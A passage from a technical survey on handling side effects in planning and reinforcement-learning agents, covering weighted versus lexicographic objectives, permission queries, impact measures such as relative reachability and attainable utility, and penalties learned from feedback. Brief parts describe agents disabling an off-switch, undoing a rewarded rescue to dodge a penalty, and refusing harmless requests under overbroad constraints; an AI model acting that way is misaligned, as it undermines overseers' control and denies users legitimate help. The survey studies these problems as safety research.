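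An exchange rate also justifies a weighted sum more directly than it justifies a slack. Take routes A (10 steps, penalty 10), B (12 steps, penalty 5) and D (16 steps, penalty 0) from the four-route example. With a slack of 4, the robot may average at most 14 steps. If it must choose either B or D for all its jobs, it takes B, because D exceeds the limit. Now suppose half of its jobs must use A. Taking B for the other half gives an average of 11 steps and a penalty of 7.5, while taking D gives 13 steps and a penalty of 5. Both are within the limit, so the robot takes D because its penalty is lower. Adding the same A jobs to both options has reversed the robot's preference, which violates independence. The slack formulation is a CMDP with its constraint on the task, and Shakerinava and colleagues note that CMDPs violate both independence and continuity. An owner with a definite exchange rate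 would never reverse their preference in this way and should use a weighted sum.

Another argument for soft treatment is that policies rarely tie on the top objective. In a strict ordering, lower objectives only break ties. If ties are rare, the lower objectives hardly ever affect the choice of policy, and a robot that ranks safety first may be safe but useless. How often ties occur depends on what the top objective measures. If every step has its own small estimated chance of an accident, two policies will seldom have the same total risk, so minimising risk almost always determines which policy is chosen.

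But ties can also be common. *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives* (Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Frozen Lake, a standard test problem in which a robot crosses a slippery grid with holes in it. The robot goes where it intends with probability 0.8, slides to each side with probability 0.1, and can't leave a hole once it falls in. Storm, a program for verifying probabilistic models, computed a policy that has the highest possible chance of reaching the target but takes 345 steps on average. Other policies have the same chance and take 34. Wandering far from the holes doesn't affect the chance of success, so a second objective can cut the number of steps by nine tenths without lowering that chance. A designer can encourage such ties by counting only specific hazards in the top objective, instead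 of adding up a risk estimate for every step.

Small estimated risks cause more trouble. Suppose the robot can choose between a 12-step route with a 0.1 per cent chance of a penalty of 5 and a 16-step route with no risk. The expected penalty of the shorter route is 0.005. A strict ordering with side effects first takes the longer route, which adds four steps to avoid 0.005 units of penalty, or 800 steps per unit. This is absurd if only a rug is at stake. If the penalty stands for a death, the same choice may be right, and Safety First requires it, so the example counts against strict orderings only for mild effects. A designer who wants to disregard negligible risks of severe effects can give the top objective a small slack, say a probability of one in a million per run, but the robot may then use all of that slack to save a single step.

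The 0.1 per cent may be a mistake. Suppose the short route is harmless, and the agent learned its expected penalty of 0.005 from misleading feedback. Under a strict ordering with side effects first, the robot avoids the route whether the detour adds four steps or four hundred. In a weighted sum with a weight of 1, the same error can add at most 0.005 of a step, and under the slack formulation the task loss can't exceed the slack. A hard constraint can therefore turn a small error in the penalty into a large task loss. Underestimating a penalty is dangerous under any formulation, because a learned penalty of zero on a harmful action removes all protection against it. Hard constraints suit effects that a designer or user can name, but are a poor choice for penalties that the agent has estimated from a few examples.

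Finally, a rule of zero side effects may leave no policy that completes the task. How often this happens depends partly on whether the agent can ask for permission.

### Prohibitions that a user can lift

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) proposes a hard-constraint method for side effects. In its example, a robot must turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can in a building with doors, carpets and boxes. Each state lists the values of features, such as the position of a box or the cleanliness of a carpet. The robot knows how its actions change these features, but only partly knows which changes the user minds. It may change free features, such as its own location, and must never change locked ones. It treats the remaining, unknown features as locked until the user says otherwise. The slack formulation has the opposite default,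 since an effect doesn't influence the agent until someone assigns it a penalty.

The robot plans with a linear program, an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are all linear. Its variables $x(s,a)$ are the expected discounted numbers of times that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$:

$$\max_{x \ge 0} \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, r(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x(s,a) = 0 \;\text{ for all } s \in S_{\text{changed}} \text{ and all } a .$$

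$S_{\text{changed}}$ contains the states in which some locked or unknown feature differs from its initial value. Further equations, omitted here, make $x$ consistent with the transition probabilities. The solution is the best policy that never changes a locked or unknown feature. Because there is no penalty term, nobody has to assign a number to how bad a dirty carpet is.

That policy may take a needlessly long route, so the robot may ask one question about a limited number of unknown features. Zhang and colleagues first discard the irrelevant features, which an optimal policy would leave unchanged whatever the user permitted. In their example, the quickest path dirties the carpet, and the next best ones move a box and open a door. A third box and an outside door are irrelevant. The robot then asks about the set of features with the smallest maximum regret, which is the most it could lose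 by not asking about a different set of the same size. In 1,500 simulated trials on a 6-by-6 grid with ten carpets, the algorithm matched exhaustive search wherever the researchers ran both. Its advantage over a greedy heuristic was largest when many features were relevant and the question could cover only some of them.

The 2018 method assumes that the robot already knows one safe policy. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) drops this assumption. The robot asks the user about one feature at a time until it either finds a safe policy or proves that none exists. If it proves that none exists, it stops and tells them it can't achieve the goal safely. A policy counts as safe only if it also reaches the goal often enough, which rules out standing still.

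The order in which the robot asks about features affects how many questions it needs. In one example, the robot can reach the switch by two routes. Both change feature 1, and one also changes feature 2 while the other changes feature 3. The user permits changes to feature 1 with probability 0.5, and to features 2 and 3 with probability 0.6 each. A robot that picks the route most likely to be safe, and asks first about the feature on it most likely to be permitted to change, asks 2.24 questions on average. A robot that asks about feature 1 first averages 1.7, because a refusal rules out both routes. The heuristics of Zhang and colleagues score each feature by how much an answer would help show either that a safe route exists or that none does. In simulations with up to 14 carpets, the heuristics needed nearly as few questions as the optimal strategy, which took about 41 seconds to compute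 each question with 14 carpets.

Prohibitions are more workable than the objection about missing policies suggests, because many apparent dead ends disappear once the user gives permission. The approach also handles some reversible effects well. Zhang and colleagues describe doors that the robot may open if it closes them again before the task ends. Given that option, their algorithm asked about the carpet and not about leaving the door open, since closing a door takes only one extra step.

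The guarantee depends on the model. The robot can't lock a rug that its state leaves out, and both papers assume that it knows all the transition probabilities. Even a small probability of slipping onto a locked carpet is enough to exclude a policy. For such cases, Zhang and colleagues suggest replacing the prohibition with an upper bound on the expected time spent in unsafe states. The robot's questions also allow only yes or no answers, so a user who would accept a dirty carpet to save an hour, but not to save a minute, can't tell the robot that. This is a serious defect for mild effects, because the right answer depends on what the robot would achieve by causing the damage.

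### Three levels instead of two

A robot that puts its task first won't exceed the slack even to avoid a fire. Mild harms also add up. With a slack of 2, a deterministic box-pushing robot takes route B and causes 5 units of penalty per run. At 20 runs a day, one robot causes 36,500 units a year and ten cause 365,000. Designers should therefore judge severity by the damage over the whole deployment, because a single run can look harmless.

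The reply to the problem of severe harm is to add a level. Shakerinava and colleagues rank safety above ordinary reward, and Saisubramanian and colleagues rank the task above tolerable side effects. Combining the two gives an order with critical safety at the top, the task in the middle and tolerable effects at the bottom. Let $C_S^{\pi}$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ causes a safety-critical effect, and $C_S^{*}$ the lowest such probability among policies that are certain to complete the task. As before, $C_0^{\pi}$ is the task cost, $C_1^{\pi}$ the penalty for tolerable effects, and $\delta$ the slack. The agent solves

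$$\min_{\pi} \; C_1^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_S^{\pi} = C_S^{*}, \qquad C_0^{\pi} \le \bar{C}_0 + \delta ,$$

where $\bar{C}_0$ is the lowest task cost among the policies that meet the safety condition. If even $C_S^{*}$ is too high, someone has to decide whether the robot should attempt the task at all.

The designer should measure the slack from $\bar{C}_0$, not from the unrestricted optimum $C_0^{*}$. Suppose route A passes the top of a staircase, where the box could fall on someone, and the other three routes don't. The safety level removes A, and the best remaining route is B, with 12 steps. A slack of 4 then permits 16 steps, so the robot takes D and the rug stays clean. If the slack were measured from $C_0^{*}$, which is 10 steps, a slack of 4 would permit only 14, and a deterministic robot would take C and cross part of the rug. A slack of 1 from $C_0^{*}$ would leave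 the robot no route.

The three-level order protects people when a robot could save time by endangering them, but the objections to strict orderings still apply to its top level. That level should contain few effects, preferably ones that someone can name and that at least one policy avoids entirely. Otherwise, small estimated risks will again determine the whole policy.

The order also doesn't deal with mild harms that add up, because they are too small for the top level and have no limit at the bottom. A budget can limit their total. If a household will accept at most 10,000 units a year and the robot makes 7,300 runs in that time, the budget is about 1.4 units per run. The robot can meet it by using D on roughly three runs in four and B on the rest, at an average of 14.9 steps. The designer then has to check that the slack is large enough to allow this.

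### Why a large weight is not a substitute

A designer might hope to do without levels by giving safety a very large weight. In a fixed environment this can work. An MDP with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies. Consider those that complete the task, and let $R(\pi)$ be the total that should have strict priority. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between its lowest and second-lowest values, and $K$ the difference between the highest and lowest task costs. Now choose any weight

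$$W > \frac{K}{\Delta}.$$

A policy that misses the lowest value of $R$ adds at least $W\Delta$ to the weighted sum, which is more than $K$, the most it could take off the task cost. Minimising $C_0^{\pi} + W R(\pi)$ therefore selects the policies with the lowest $R$ and, among these, the one with the lowest task cost, as a strict ordering would. In the four-route example, the two lowest penalties are 0 and 4, and the task costs range from 10 to 16 steps, so any weight above 6/4, or 1.5, puts side effects strictly first.

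The same weight of 1.5 fails when the robot must choose between the 12-step route with a 0.1 per cent chance of a penalty of 5 and the clean 16-step route. The weighted sums are 12.0075 and 16, so the robot takes the risk. Only a weight above 800 would prevent this, and a rarer accident would require an even larger weight.

Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a working paper on governing AI agents, puts the point in general form. A safe action brings a reward of 0. A risky action brings $G$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and with probability $\varepsilon$ it violates a hard constraint and costs a finite penalty $M$. The risky action has the higher expected reward whenever

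$$(1-\varepsilon)G - \varepsilon M > 0, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \varepsilon < \frac{G}{G+M}.$$

With $G = 1$ and $M = 10^6$, the agent takes the risky action whenever the probability of a violation is below about one in a million. Raising $M$ lowers this threshold but never to zero, and very large values make the problem numerically harder to solve. Bounding the probability of violation at zero excludes the risky action whenever $\varepsilon > 0$.

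Besanson presents this as a narrow claim about finite penalties, and it depends on an assumption about values. If the owner's preferences satisfy continuity, taking a small enough risk is the correct choice, and maximizing the weighted sum leads to it. The example counts against large weights only where no amount of reward could make up for the violation. It is also compatible with the result for a fixed MDP, because there the designer knows the smallest $\varepsilon$ and can choose $M$ accordingly. Shakerinava and colleagues likewise say that their theory describes preferences that hold in any environment, and that a simpler single reward may be enough in one that is known and fixed. That exception doesn't cover a robot vacuum cleaner sold to a million homes, because it has to work in many different environments.

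### Orders that change with context

The right order of objectives may depend on where the agent is. Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian (2025), in *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, describe a car with three objectives: minimizing travel time, keeping pedestrians safe and avoiding uneven surfaces. Pedestrian safety comes first in busy urban areas, and travel time comes first on a highway. In a construction zone, avoiding uneven surfaces comes first, then pedestrian safety, then travel time. Each state belongs to one context, and where several contexts overlap, a ranking of them determines which one applies.

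Their planner computes a separate policy for each context, as if that context applied everywhere, and then combines them by taking each state's action from the policy for its context. These actions may conflict, for example if the urban policy sends the car onto the highway and the highway policy sends it straight back. The planner therefore computes the probability of reaching the destination from every state and treats a probability of zero as a conflict. It then recomputes the policy for the lowest-ranked context involved while holding the actions in higher-ranked contexts fixed. If the conflict persists, it includes the next context up, and so on. Rustagi and colleagues state that this procedure finds a conflict-free policy whenever one exists. If nobody has specified which context each state belongs to, the planner infers this from examples of expert behaviour.

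Letting every objective change rank between contexts can be dangerous. The highway order ranks travel time above pedestrian safety because highways usually have no pedestrians. Under a strict ordering, though, the safety of a stranded motorist walking along the road would matter only in choosing between equally fast policies. It is safer to keep critical effects at the top in every context and reorder only the lower levels. A household robot could rank quiet above its task at night and below it during the day, but always rank avoiding injuries above both.

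Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, propose a similar division for frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models. They treat helpfulness, fluency, concision and style as soft preferences. Privacy, legality, honesty, consent, severe safety risks and the protection of third parties may have to be hard or nearly hard constraints, depending on the situation. The system first discards every action that breaks an active constraint, then uses its soft preferences to choose the best remaining action. If no action remains, or if the system can't determine which constraints apply, it can ask for clarification, refuse, or refer the matter to a person. Besanson puts such referrals in a separate class, escalation constraints.

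Zhou and colleagues support the division with a short proof. Suppose two actions receive the same scores in two situations, but a constraint that reverses their correct order applies in only one of them. No fixed weighting of the scores can then choose correctly in both. For example, a request to summarise a document is harmless if the document is the user's own, but sensitive if it contains someone else's data. The proof works because the scores leave out whose data it is, and Zhou and colleagues accept that a single score could be adequate if it included such facts. They also warn that overly broad constraints lead a system to refuse harmless requests, and suggest measuring how often this happens. Their position paper doesn't include a complete algorithm or experiments, so whether a model can reliably recognise which constraints are active remains open.

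### Choosing for a particular effect

A designer can choose between a soft and a hard constraint separately for each effect and each class of action. In Besanson's example, a customer-service assistant answers routine questions and decides on credit, and only the credit decisions need the full set of constraints.

When the considerations below conflict, severity should take precedence. Breaking a cheap vase is irreversible, but a soft constraint is enough because the harm is minor. Injuring a person calls for a hard constraint, even if every route carries some risk of injury or the agent is unsure how to score it. For severe effects, the designer can use the other considerations to choose the form of the hard constraint.

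| Consideration | Favours a soft constraint | Favours a hard constraint | Difficult case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | The damage is tolerable even when summed over the whole deployment | A single occurrence is unacceptable | Mild each time but serious in total: add a budget |
| Reversibility | Someone can undo the damage at modest cost | The damage is severe and permanent | The agent can undo it: allow it on condition that the agent does so before the task ends |
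| Exchange rate | Someone can say how much delay the damage is worth, or what delay is acceptable | No saving would justify the damage, or an outside obligation forbids it | A definite rate favours a weighted sum; a limit on delay alone favours a slack |
| Certainty of the penalty | The agent has estimated the penalty from limited feedback | A person can name the effect, and the model represents it reliably | Severe but uncertain: treat the feature as locked and ask |
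| Feasibility | Every policy that completes the task may cause the effect | Some policy completes the task without any risk of the effect | Severe and unavoidable: stop and tell the user, and proceed at the lowest risk only with permission |

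## Obtaining the side-effect penalty

The formulations above all need a penalty $R_N(s,a)$, which a newly deployed agent usually lacks. A designer can either use an impact measure or have the agent learn the penalty from feedback. An impact measure is a general formula for how much the agent has changed the world or changed what it can still do there, and it doesn't require a list of harmful effects. A learned penalty comes from feedback on particular actions, such as a user objecting when the robot pushes a box over the rug. The main impact measures date from 2018 to 2022, and work from 2025 and 2026 mostly reuses parts of them.

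### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, build an impact measure from two parts. A baseline state $s'_t$ serves as the point of comparison, and a deviation $d$ measures how far the actual state $s_t$ is from it. With a fixed weight $\beta$, the agent receives

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

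One simple deviation is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. For any two states $x$ and $y$, let

$$\rho(x;y) = \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor. With $\gamma_r = 1$, $\rho(x;y)$ is the highest probability of ever getting from $x$ to $y$. The unreachability measure is $1 - \rho(s_t;s'_t)$. Any irreversible change that rules out a return brings it to its maximum, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the next ninety-nine.

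Relative reachability instead averages the loss of access over all states:

$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\big(\rho(s'_t;s)-\rho(s_t;s),\,0\big).$$

Suppose a robot can move freely around a room of vases, which it can break but not mend. Take $\gamma_r = 1$ and the intact room as the baseline. Breaking one vase makes every state in which that vase is whole unreachable. These are half of all states, so the deviation is 0.5. Breaking a second vase raises it to 0.75. The measure distinguishes one broken vase from two, but each further vase adds half as much as the one before, and the tenth adds only about 0.001. A designer could counter this by weighting some states more than others, and Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning such weights from human feedback.

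The same arithmetic shows how an impact measure can penalise good effects. If the robot mops up a stain that it can't put back, half of all states become unreachable and the deviation is again 0.5. The formula doesn't distinguish changes people want from changes they don't. Krakovna and colleagues rely on $\beta$ to separate intended effects from side effects. The reward for making an omelette should outweigh the penalty for breaking eggs, while the small gain from a shortcut should not outweigh the penalty for breaking a vase. This lets the agent make changes that the task requires, but it is still penalised for helpful changes that earn no task reward.

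### Choosing the baseline

The baseline is a reference point for measuring impact, not a standard of good performance, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out. It matters most when things other than the robot also move. Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines.

The simplest baseline for measuring side effects is the starting state. "Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability" tests this baseline in an environment where a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish towards a hungry customer, who will eat it. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent penalized for differences from the starting state has an incentive to take the dish off the belt.

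The inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted. It removes the incentive to interfere but can give the agent a reason to undo what it was rewarded for. In a second test, a vase is about to fall off the end of a belt, and the agent earns a reward for removing it. The vase would have broken without the agent, so every further moment with an intact vase counts as a deviation. The agent can collect its reward, then avoid further penalties by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break.

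The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. Each change then counts once, when the agent makes it, and the agent gains nothing by undoing a rescue. But comparing only the immediate results misses delayed effects. For example, a vase that the agent puts on a conveyor belt is still whole after one step, even if it will break later. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate the agent doing nothing from then on, starting from both the actual state and the baseline state, and compare the two sequences.

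They trained agents on these tests and on a third, in which the shortest path pushes a box irretrievably into a corner. The table gives scores for relative reachability with discounting, averaged over 20 runs. A score of 1 means the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one.

| Test | No penalty | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi on the belt | 0.8 | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 |
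| Vase on the belt | 0.98 | High | 0 | High |
| Box and corner | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 | Near 1 |

With the wrong baseline, the penalty made the agent behave worse than it did with no penalty. The good results also depended on information that a designer may lack. Krakovna and colleagues chose $\beta$ separately for each test from eight values between 0.1 and 300, using a score that already counted the side effect. Their agents also had a perfect simulator of inaction and tracked reachability between all pairs of states, which is feasible only in very small worlds.

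Doing nothing isn't always a harmless baseline. On a winding road, a car whose driver does nothing will crash. Spilling coffee in the car then incurs no penalty under the stepwise baseline, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Following the road would be a better baseline, but someone has to specify a suitable baseline for each task.

### Attainable utility and future tasks

Reachability treats every state as equally worth reaching. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the states with a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1,\dots,R_n$, which stand for other goals that the agent might have. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most reward of type $R_i$ that the agent could still collect, on average, after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\varnothing$ be the action of doing nothing. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) uses the penalty

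$$P(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

and, for positive auxiliary rewards, trains the agent on

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{P(s,a)}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)} .$$

Suppose one auxiliary reward is higher when the vase is intact and another is higher when the robot stands near the far door. The robot can still collect 10 of the first and 8 of the second if it waits, but 4 and 9 if it walks through the vase. The penalty is $6 + 1 = 7$, and dividing by 18, the total for waiting, gives 0.39. At Turner and colleagues' default of $\lambda = 0.67$, walking through the vase reduces the robot's reward by 0.26.

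This calculation penalises the robot for getting closer to the door, although nobody objects to that. Turner and colleagues penalise increases in what the agent can attain, as well as decreases, so that the agent doesn't resist correction. If waiting would lead to someone switching the agent off, disabling the switch increases what the agent can attain, and a penalty on decreases alone would permit it. But penalising every change can discourage the agent from making desirable ones, as Krakovna and colleagues observe.

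Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small gridworlds with randomly drawn auxiliary rewards. Five such rewards were enough for the agent to avoid side effects that none of them described, probably because breaking a vase or blocking a path interferes with many goals at once. The version that learned without a model of the world failed the off-switch test because its one-step comparison undercounted the delayed consequences of disabling the switch. With $\lambda$ above 1, the agent never finished its task. Turner and colleagues propose starting with a high $\lambda$ and lowering it until the agent becomes useful, which at least doesn't require the designer to know the side effects in advance.

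In 2020 Krakovna and other co-authors proposed rewarding the agent for keeping future tasks possible. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, restate the formula. If task $i$ has probability $F(i)$ and the agent could achieve it from state $s'$ with value $V_i^*(s')$, the agent receives a bonus at the end of its run of

$$\beta \sum_i F(i)\, V_i^*(s').$$

Before the end, the agent receives the same sum multiplied by $1-\gamma$, the probability that the next task begins now. Suppose that $\gamma = 1$, $\beta = 10$ and the next task is equally likely to be moving a vase or posting a letter. If the vase is intact but the front door is locked, only moving the vase is possible, and the bonus at the end is 5. Breaking the vase reduces this bonus to 0 and unlocking the door raises it to 10, so the agent may unlock doors without being asked.

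A reference state removes that incentive. In a deterministic environment, the formula then uses $\min\big(V_i^*(s'), V_i^*(s'_t)\big)$ in place of $V_i^*(s')$, where $s'_t$ is the baseline state. It neither rewards nor penalises good effects, such as unlocking the door when it is locked in the baseline, but breaking the vase still incurs a penalty of 5.

### The future welfare of other agents

The formulas so far protect the agent's own options, a limitation that *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) also notes. A tall robot that puts the salt on the top shelf can still reach it, but a short person can't. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues base the bonus on other agents instead. They give the acting agent a set of possible value functions $V$ for whoever uses the environment next, with probabilities $\Pr(V)$, and add a term when its run ends in state $s'$:

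$$\alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2\, F(s').$$

Here $r_1$ is the agent's own reward, and the "caring coefficients" $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are fixed weights. $F(s')$ can be the average or worst case of $V(s')$. To focus on harm, the designer can use the average of $\min(V(s'),V(s_0))$, which gives no credit for leaving others better off than they were in the initial state $s_0$.

The average version was tested in a simulated kitchen. Each cell below gives the acting agent's extra steps, then the next agent's. The middle method uses the acting agent's own future tasks, without a reference state.

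| Scenario | No added term | Own future tasks | Next agent's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing the fridge after making salad | 0, next fails | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Removing peanut traces | 0, next fails | 1, next fails | 2, 0 |
| Putting the salt back | 0, next fails | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Preheating the oven for cookies | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

In the peanut scenario, the acting agent has no allergy, so when it plans for its own return, it cleans the kitchen but does not disinfect it. An agent that considers its allergic successor does both. In the last row, the agent spends a step on help that nobody requested. The agent in these tests knew exactly what its successor wanted, which is the hardest thing to find out in a real kitchen.

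A large weight on other agents can also do damage. In another test, crossing a garden reduces its owner's reward by 20. With a weight of 10 on the owner's welfare, each crossing reduces the acting agent's reward by 200, so it builds a fence, which reduces its reward by 50. The fence forces a third agent to walk further. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that wrong beliefs about others can make the method harmful and that different agents' rewards may not be comparable. The agent may also avoid finishing to postpone a bad final term. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen with the average version if there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward and some policy is certain to finish.

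### What recent work has kept

Turner and co-authors later applied AUP with a single auxiliary reward to SafeLife, a more complicated simulated environment, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues report that it worked well there. Researchers now tend to reuse one component and change the rest. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) list three limitations of AUP: it requires the optimal values for every auxiliary reward, has no principled way of choosing $\lambda$ for a given safety target, and gives no guarantee about how often violations occur. Their method keeps the sum of absolute differences but applies it to scores from arbitrary overseers and adjusts the weight during operation.

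*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) keeps the stepwise inaction baseline but averages only the negative changes. The agent is therefore not penalized for improvements, but the penalty no longer protects against an agent that disables its off-switch. *Focused Skill Discovery* (Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen, 2025) uses a simpler measure while an agent learns reusable skills. Each skill has target variables, such as the position of a wrench, and its side effects are the expected number of other variables that differ between its start and its end. Skills learned with this penalty avoided side effects in later tasks without any change to the task reward. But the penalty measures changes from the starting state, so in a busy environment it would also count changes that other people made. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites relative reachability only as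 background when discussing agents that use tools.

Most of these methods subtract the impact measure from the task reward with a fixed weight $\lambda$, but a designer can also use it as the second objective $R_2$ and limit the task loss with a slack. The designer then doesn't have to choose $\lambda$, but the agent may use all of its slack to reduce an impact that nobody minds. AUP suits this use because $P(s,a)$ depends only on the current state and action. The inaction baseline also depends on elapsed time, so the state would have to include a clock.

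### Learning the penalty from feedback

Unlike a person, an impact measure can't distinguish a mopped floor from a broken vase. Saisubramanian and colleagues add that the choice of baseline and deviation strongly affects the agent's behaviour, and that impact measures require knowledge of how the environment works. Their alternative has three steps.

1. The agent collects data on the penalties of particular actions in particular states.
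2. It fits a regression model to these data, which predicts $R_N(s,a)$ for states and actions on which it has no feedback.
3. It puts the predictions into the augmented MDP and computes a new policy within the slack.

For the second step, Saisubramanian and colleagues used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They chose its settings by random search with threefold cross-validation. For each candidate combination of settings, the program fits the model to two thirds of the data and tests it on the remaining third, repeating this until each third has been used for testing. It then keeps the settings with the smallest squared error. Other regression methods would also work.

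The first step largely determines what the agent can learn. Most people can't assign an exact number to a side effect, so several forms of feedback only sort actions into acceptable and unacceptable. The agent records a penalty of 0 for acceptable actions and a fixed penalty $k$ for unacceptable ones. In the experiments, $k$ was the largest penalty in the problem.

| Feedback | How it works | Bias or limitation |
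|---|---|---|
| Random queries | A person states the exact penalty for randomly chosen states and actions | Covers the states evenly, but few people can give exact penalties |
| Strict approval | A person rejects every harmful action in a random sample | Mild harm counts as severe |
| Lenient approval | A person rejects only severely harmful actions in a random sample | Mild harm counts as none |
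| Corrections | A person watches the robot perform its task, stops it before a harmful action and names a better one | All other actions in that state count as harmful, and the person has to watch constantly |
| Demonstrations | A person performs the whole task, and the robot marks its own action as harmful wherever it would have acted differently | Harmless differences count as harm, and the robot learns nothing about states off the demonstrated path |
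| Exploration | The robot mostly follows its task policy but sometimes tries a random action, and receives the penalty | The data come mainly from around the usual path, and trying actions may be unsafe outside a simulator |

A small example shows when strict and lenient approval each fail. Suppose one path crosses two severely sensitive cells with a penalty of 10 each, and another crosses three mildly sensitive cells with a penalty of 5 each. The true totals are 20 and 15. With strict approval and $k = 10$, the robot learns totals of 20 and 30 and takes the more harmful path. With lenient approval, it learns 20 and 0 and correctly takes the mild path. Now add a longer path that does no harm. Under strict approval, this path has a total of 0, and the robot takes it if the slack is large enough. Under lenient approval, the mild path also has a total of 0, so the robot takes the mild path because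 it is shorter, and causes avoidable mild harm.

Demonstrations have a different weakness. If the robot would pass a pillar on the left, a person who happens to pass it on the right teaches the robot that going left is harmful. Corrections contain more information, because a person steps in only when something is wrong. But if only one of the five actions in a state is harmful, a single correction still marks four as harmful.

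### The box-pushing and driving experiments

Saisubramanian and colleagues compared these forms of feedback in two simulated domains, each with five problems on 15-by-15 grids that differed in their layout of sensitive areas. In the driving domain, each move had a cost of 2 at low speed and 1 at high speed. The penalty for driving through a puddle at high speed was 10 if a pedestrian was near and 5 otherwise, the same two values as in box-pushing. An oracle stood in for the human and answered up to 7,000 queries. The results are averages over 100 trials of planning and execution.

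Two agents served as bounds on performance, one with a perfect model of the side effects and one that ignored them. The learning agents had just enough slack to avoid the side effects wherever that was possible.

Corrections needed the fewest samples. Random queries and strict approval also reduced the penalty considerably with 500 queries. Lenient approval did worse because it left out mild side effects. Demonstrations were better than no feedback but didn't reliably minimise side effects, even with a larger budget. They provided few examples of harmful actions, and the demonstrated path sometimes exceeded the allowed slack. Exploration worked about equally well whether the agent tried random actions 10, 50 or 90 per cent of the time. Its data came mostly from states near the original path, but those states matter most for the task.

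These results are good, but the learning problem was easy. The box-pushing model had only two inputs, whether the robot was pushing the box and which of three surfaces was under it. That makes six combinations, which 500 random queries cover many times. The driving model had three inputs with two values each. The experiments therefore show how the forms of feedback differ, but give little indication of how many queries a robot would need in a house full of different objects. Krakovna and colleagues had similar doubts about human oversight in general. They were unsure whether an agent could learn a general rule for avoiding side effects this way, and expected a built-in penalty to be more robust.

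The weighted sum did poorly at every query budget when it used penalties the agent had learned from random queries. With a perfect model of the side effects it did much better, and sometimes came close to the best possible result. This supports the earlier argument that errors in the penalty do less harm with a slack than with a weight. The comparison somewhat favored the slack, though, because each problem had a slack suited to it, while the same weight was used for all of them.

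To test unavoidable effects, the researchers modified the box-pushing problems so that every path to the goal crossed a sensitive surface, and they allowed a slack of 15 per cent of the expected task cost. Strict approval now did worse, as expected from the example above, because the robot had to choose between mild and severe harm and couldn't tell them apart. Demonstrations now did as well as the other methods. The driving domain has no unavoidable effects, since a car can always slow down for a puddle.

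Performance also suffered when the state lacked the relevant features. Without the surface type, the box-pushing model's only input was whether the robot was pushing the box. Some pushes were harmful and others weren't, so the feedback on them conflicts, and a regression can do no better than average it. If a tenth of the sampled pushes incur a penalty of 10, a tenth incur 5 and the rest incur nothing, the model predicts 1.5 for every push. The robot minimises that penalty by pushing as little as possible, so it takes the shortest path across the rug, as it did before. More feedback of the same kind can't help, so the designer has to add a feature that distinguishes the rug from the floor.

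### Choosing what to ask and how

Each form of feedback has a different weakness, so an agent may do better by combining several. Advice about a single action may change the estimated reward only slightly, according to *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), while a person who rates a whole episode may be judging only one striking moment in it. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes six forms, including ratings, comparisons, corrections and demonstrations, in one framework. In each, a person chooses from a set of options, and a rule translates the choice into trajectories.

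Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, let the agent choose both the states to ask about and the form of the question. The agent first groups states with similar features. It then asks more questions in groups where the latest feedback disagreed most with its predictions, but always asks at least one in each group. To choose a format $f$ in round $t$, it maximises

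$$\frac{\psi(f)}{\mathcal{V}_f\, C(f)} + \sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n_f+\epsilon}} .$$

Here $\psi(f)$ is the probability that the person will answer in that format, $C(f)$ is the effort it takes them, and $n_f$ is how often they have used it. The second term makes the agent more likely to try formats it has rarely used, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero when $n_f$ is zero. $\mathcal{V}_f$ is the average divergence between the feedback and the model's predictions after training. Anand and Saisubramanian call $\mathcal{V}_f$ the information gain and say that the agent maximises it, but the formula divides by it and so favours formats with low divergence. Anyone who implements the method will need to decide whether to favour high or low divergence.

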